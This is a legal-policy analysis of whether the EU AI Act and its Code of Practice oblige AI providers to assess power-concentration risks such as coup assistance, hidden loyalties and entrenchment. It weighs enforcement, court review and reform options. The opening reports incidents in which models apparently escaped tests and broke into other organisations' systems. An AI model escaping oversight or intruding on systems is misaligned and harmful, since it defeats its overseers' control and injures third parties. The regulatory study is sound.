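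By November all the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, Virkkunen said in DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models had caused them. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment in response, according to a summary of a report by Rapporteur in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

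That last question comes closest to risk identification, but it concerns past incidents that fall under cyber offence and loss of control. The Commission does not seem to have opened formal proceedings or imposed a fine by early December 2026. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations are possible.

She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Companies have to report serious incidents, and a break-in leaves traces on the victim's servers. If the regulator can miss such incidents, it is much more likely to miss a risk that nobody wrote down.

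The incidents may also settle whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute this. The answer matters for Case B because, if the Act does not cover such models, the AI Office would find it hard to ask about a loyalty in a model that a company had not yet released.

### How a challenge might go

Suppose a signatory releases a flagship model in the EU in early 2027. It writes in its Model Report that a team reviewed the five types of risk and found no systemic risks beyond the specified four. The AI Office raises power concentration in a compliance dialogue, gets a vague answer, and formally requests the company's list of candidate risks and the supporting analysis. The company sends a list that doesn't include power concentration.

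#### What the AI Office would argue

The AI Office would probably begin with the Code, whose signatories have promised to draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1. The company cannot show that anyone considered one of those examples, power concentration, and it did not analyse the risk's characteristics and sources.

This would not be enough for a fine, because the Code is voluntary and fines under Article 101 are for infringements of the Act. But the company could no longer point to the Code as proof that it complies with Article 55, at least for its search for further risks.

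The AI Office would then cite Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess "possible" systemic risks, and argue that a company cannot have assessed a risk it never looked at. On this argument, the Office does not have to prove that the model would make a coup succeed, only that the danger was foreseeable and serious enough to need an assessment. Its evidence could include the Code's appendix, Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups and, if the company has one, the company's own rule against helping people seize power.

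The Commission has shown under the Digital Services Act that it will punish a poor risk assessment. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing in its duty to assess systemic risks from illegal products, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*, a news report on a later stage of the case. The comparison is limited because the Digital Services Act explicitly requires the largest platforms to assess the spread of illegal content, while the AI Act does not list power concentration as a risk.

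#### What the provider would answer

The provider would first argue that Article 55 covers only systemic risks, and that the word "possible" does not extend it to every imaginable harm. It would also argue that help with a coup is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and cite the chairs' statement that the obligations should cover only frontier risks. This position is respectable if the provider did the analysis, but weaker if it produces the explanation only after the AI Office has asked, because being right about the risk does not satisfy the duty to assess it.

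Next, the provider would say that it relied on the Code, as the Commission had told it to. It would argue that the Code leaves the final judgement to the signatory, so the Commission should not punish a provider for a judgement the Commission dislikes. That defence works only if the provider followed the Code's process, and in this example it did not.

The provider's best argument would be that it lacked fair warning. A fine requires intent or negligence, and EU law requires penalties to rest on sufficiently clear rules. The Code doesn't define "concentration of power", the Commission has published no guidance on it, and the AI Office apparently didn't ask about it in its first requests. A court could well cancel or reduce a fine on these grounds. But the argument fails for any later model, because by then the provider will have received a letter from the AI Office on this subject.

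If the provider had instead considered the risk and kept a reasoned analysis, the AI Office would have to show that the analysis was wrong or careless. It might do this for coup assistance by running its own test. For a hidden loyalty, it could question whether the provider's controls would stop the provider's own leaders, but it would struggle to prove an infringement without evidence of a plot. For entrenchment, the provider would probably win, because the government using the model holds most of the evidence about how it is used.

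#### How a court might review it

A provider could ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and either side could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges would decide for themselves what Article 3(65) means, including whether "specific to the high-impact capabilities" limits individual risks. They would probably defer more on technical questions, such as how much a model improves a plan for a coup. EU courts generally check that the evidence for such findings is accurate, complete and capable of supporting the conclusion, without repeating the assessment. They have full control over the fine and can cancel, reduce or increase it.

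The case might take several years, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then. The case's main value would be a binding interpretation of the definition. Neither side can be confident of getting the interpretation it wants, so both have a reason to settle during the dialogue. The company might agree to assess coup assistance for its next model, and the AI Office would avoid testing an undefined phrase in court.

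Other people have little chance of forcing the Commission to pursue an omission. The right to complain does not oblige it to act, and EU courts rarely let individuals or campaign groups sue it for failing to open a case. If the AI Office decides not to pursue an omission, that decision is usually final in practice.

### Providers that have not signed

The AI Office would have only the argument from Article 55 against a non-signatory such as Meta. The company never promised to draw on the appendix, to read unclear wording in light of the Code's purpose or to follow the AI Office's guidance. It also doesn't have to give the AI Office a Model Report. The Act requires technical documentation, which for models with systemic risk covers evaluations and adversarial testing, but not a list of the risks the company considered and rejected. The AI Office would usually have to ask for such a list.

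The Commission warns in its 2025 guidelines that providers outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. It also suggests that such a provider compare its measures with those in the Code, which would lead the provider to the appendix entry on concentration of power. Mätzler similarly reads the first requests as showing that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters another way.

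A non-signatory could not argue in court that it relied on a procedure the Commission recommended. But it could defend any method that met the Act, and the AI Office could not fault it for skipping a step that exists only in the Code. If it considered power concentration and recorded its reasons for leaving it out, its position under Article 55 is much the same as a signatory's.

### Ways to make the duty firmer

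The AI Office and others could make a challenge easier or unnecessary in four ways, which differ mainly in how much discretion they would leave the provider.

| Option | Who would have to act | Could a signatory still find the risk not systemic? | Effect on non-signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information that signatories must take into account | AI Office or Scientific Panel | Yes | Makes it harder to claim ignorance |
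| Interpretive guidance | AI Office | Yes, but by clearer criteria | Shows how the Commission will apply the Act |
| Fifth specified risk | Those who revise the Code, and signatories that accept the change | No | A standard of comparison |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Depends on the standard | Open to every provider |

#### Information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel

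This is the quickest option, because Measure 2.1 already commits signatories to considering such information. A short paper on how models could help a small group take power would be enough. It could set out the three cases and point to existing tests. After that, no signatory could credibly claim to have overlooked the risk.

The objection is that a paper would change very little for a company that does not want to find the risk. The company could take the paper into account and still reject its conclusions, and the measure doesn't require a written reply. A paper about entrenchment would also be politically awkward, because it would have to describe things that governments do, possibly including governments in the EU. The panel could write it with less embarrassment than the Commission.

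#### Interpretive guidance

Guidance from the AI Office could settle several doubts that a provider would exploit in court. It could say that "concentration of power" includes political power, that signatories must consider every example in the appendix, and that a Model Report should give a reason for each example the signatory rejects. The European Commission published a report in October 2026 that does something similar for the Code's rules on who manages risk inside a company, so the Commission already has a format to follow.

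But guidance cannot extend the Act, and a court could disregard it. Guidance might also narrow the duty. If the AI Office adopted a broad version of the chairs' view on frontier risks, providers would have a ready reason to drop entrenchment. And if providers had to explain each rejected example, they could write a dozen standard paragraphs and copy them from one report to the next. Even so, the AI Office could question those paragraphs, while now it may have no explanation to question.

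#### A fifth specified risk

Adding power concentration to Appendix 1.4 would settle whether signatories must identify it as a systemic risk. Every signatory would have to assess it in full, using capability tiers.

That is also the main objection, since suitable tests are missing and capability tiers are poorly suited to hidden loyalties. If the entry were added too early, companies might invent weak tests to have something to report. The drafters would also have to define an illegitimate seizure of power precisely enough for engineers to use, and a definition broad enough to include entrenchment would lead companies to judge the policies of elected governments. The drafters could reduce these problems by limiting the entry to help with an illegal seizure of state power. That would cover Case A and leave the other two cases to the open-ended step.

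A provider could also argue that the new entry goes beyond the Act's definition. If it objected strongly, it could refuse the new version or leave the Code.

No such change appears imminent, and the Commission does not seem to have announced a revision as of early December 2026. The chairs recommended that the Commission review the safety chapter regularly, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. They suggested, for example, a review every two years, which would put the first around July 2027.

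#### Harmonised standards

A standard that required providers to assess power concentration would give them the strongest legal reason to do so, because it would carry a presumption of conformity. Companies that will not sign the Code might accept a technical standard. Under the Code, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards for the provisions those standards cover.

The presumption would also apply to a standard that left power concentration out. A provider that followed such a standard could omit the risk with more legal protection than the Code gives it today. A standard without power concentration is a real possibility because standards bodies work slowly and by consensus, company engineers do much of the drafting, and the subject is political and hard to measure. Anyone who wants a firmer duty would do better to obtain guidance first, so that the standard's drafters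 have something definite to include.
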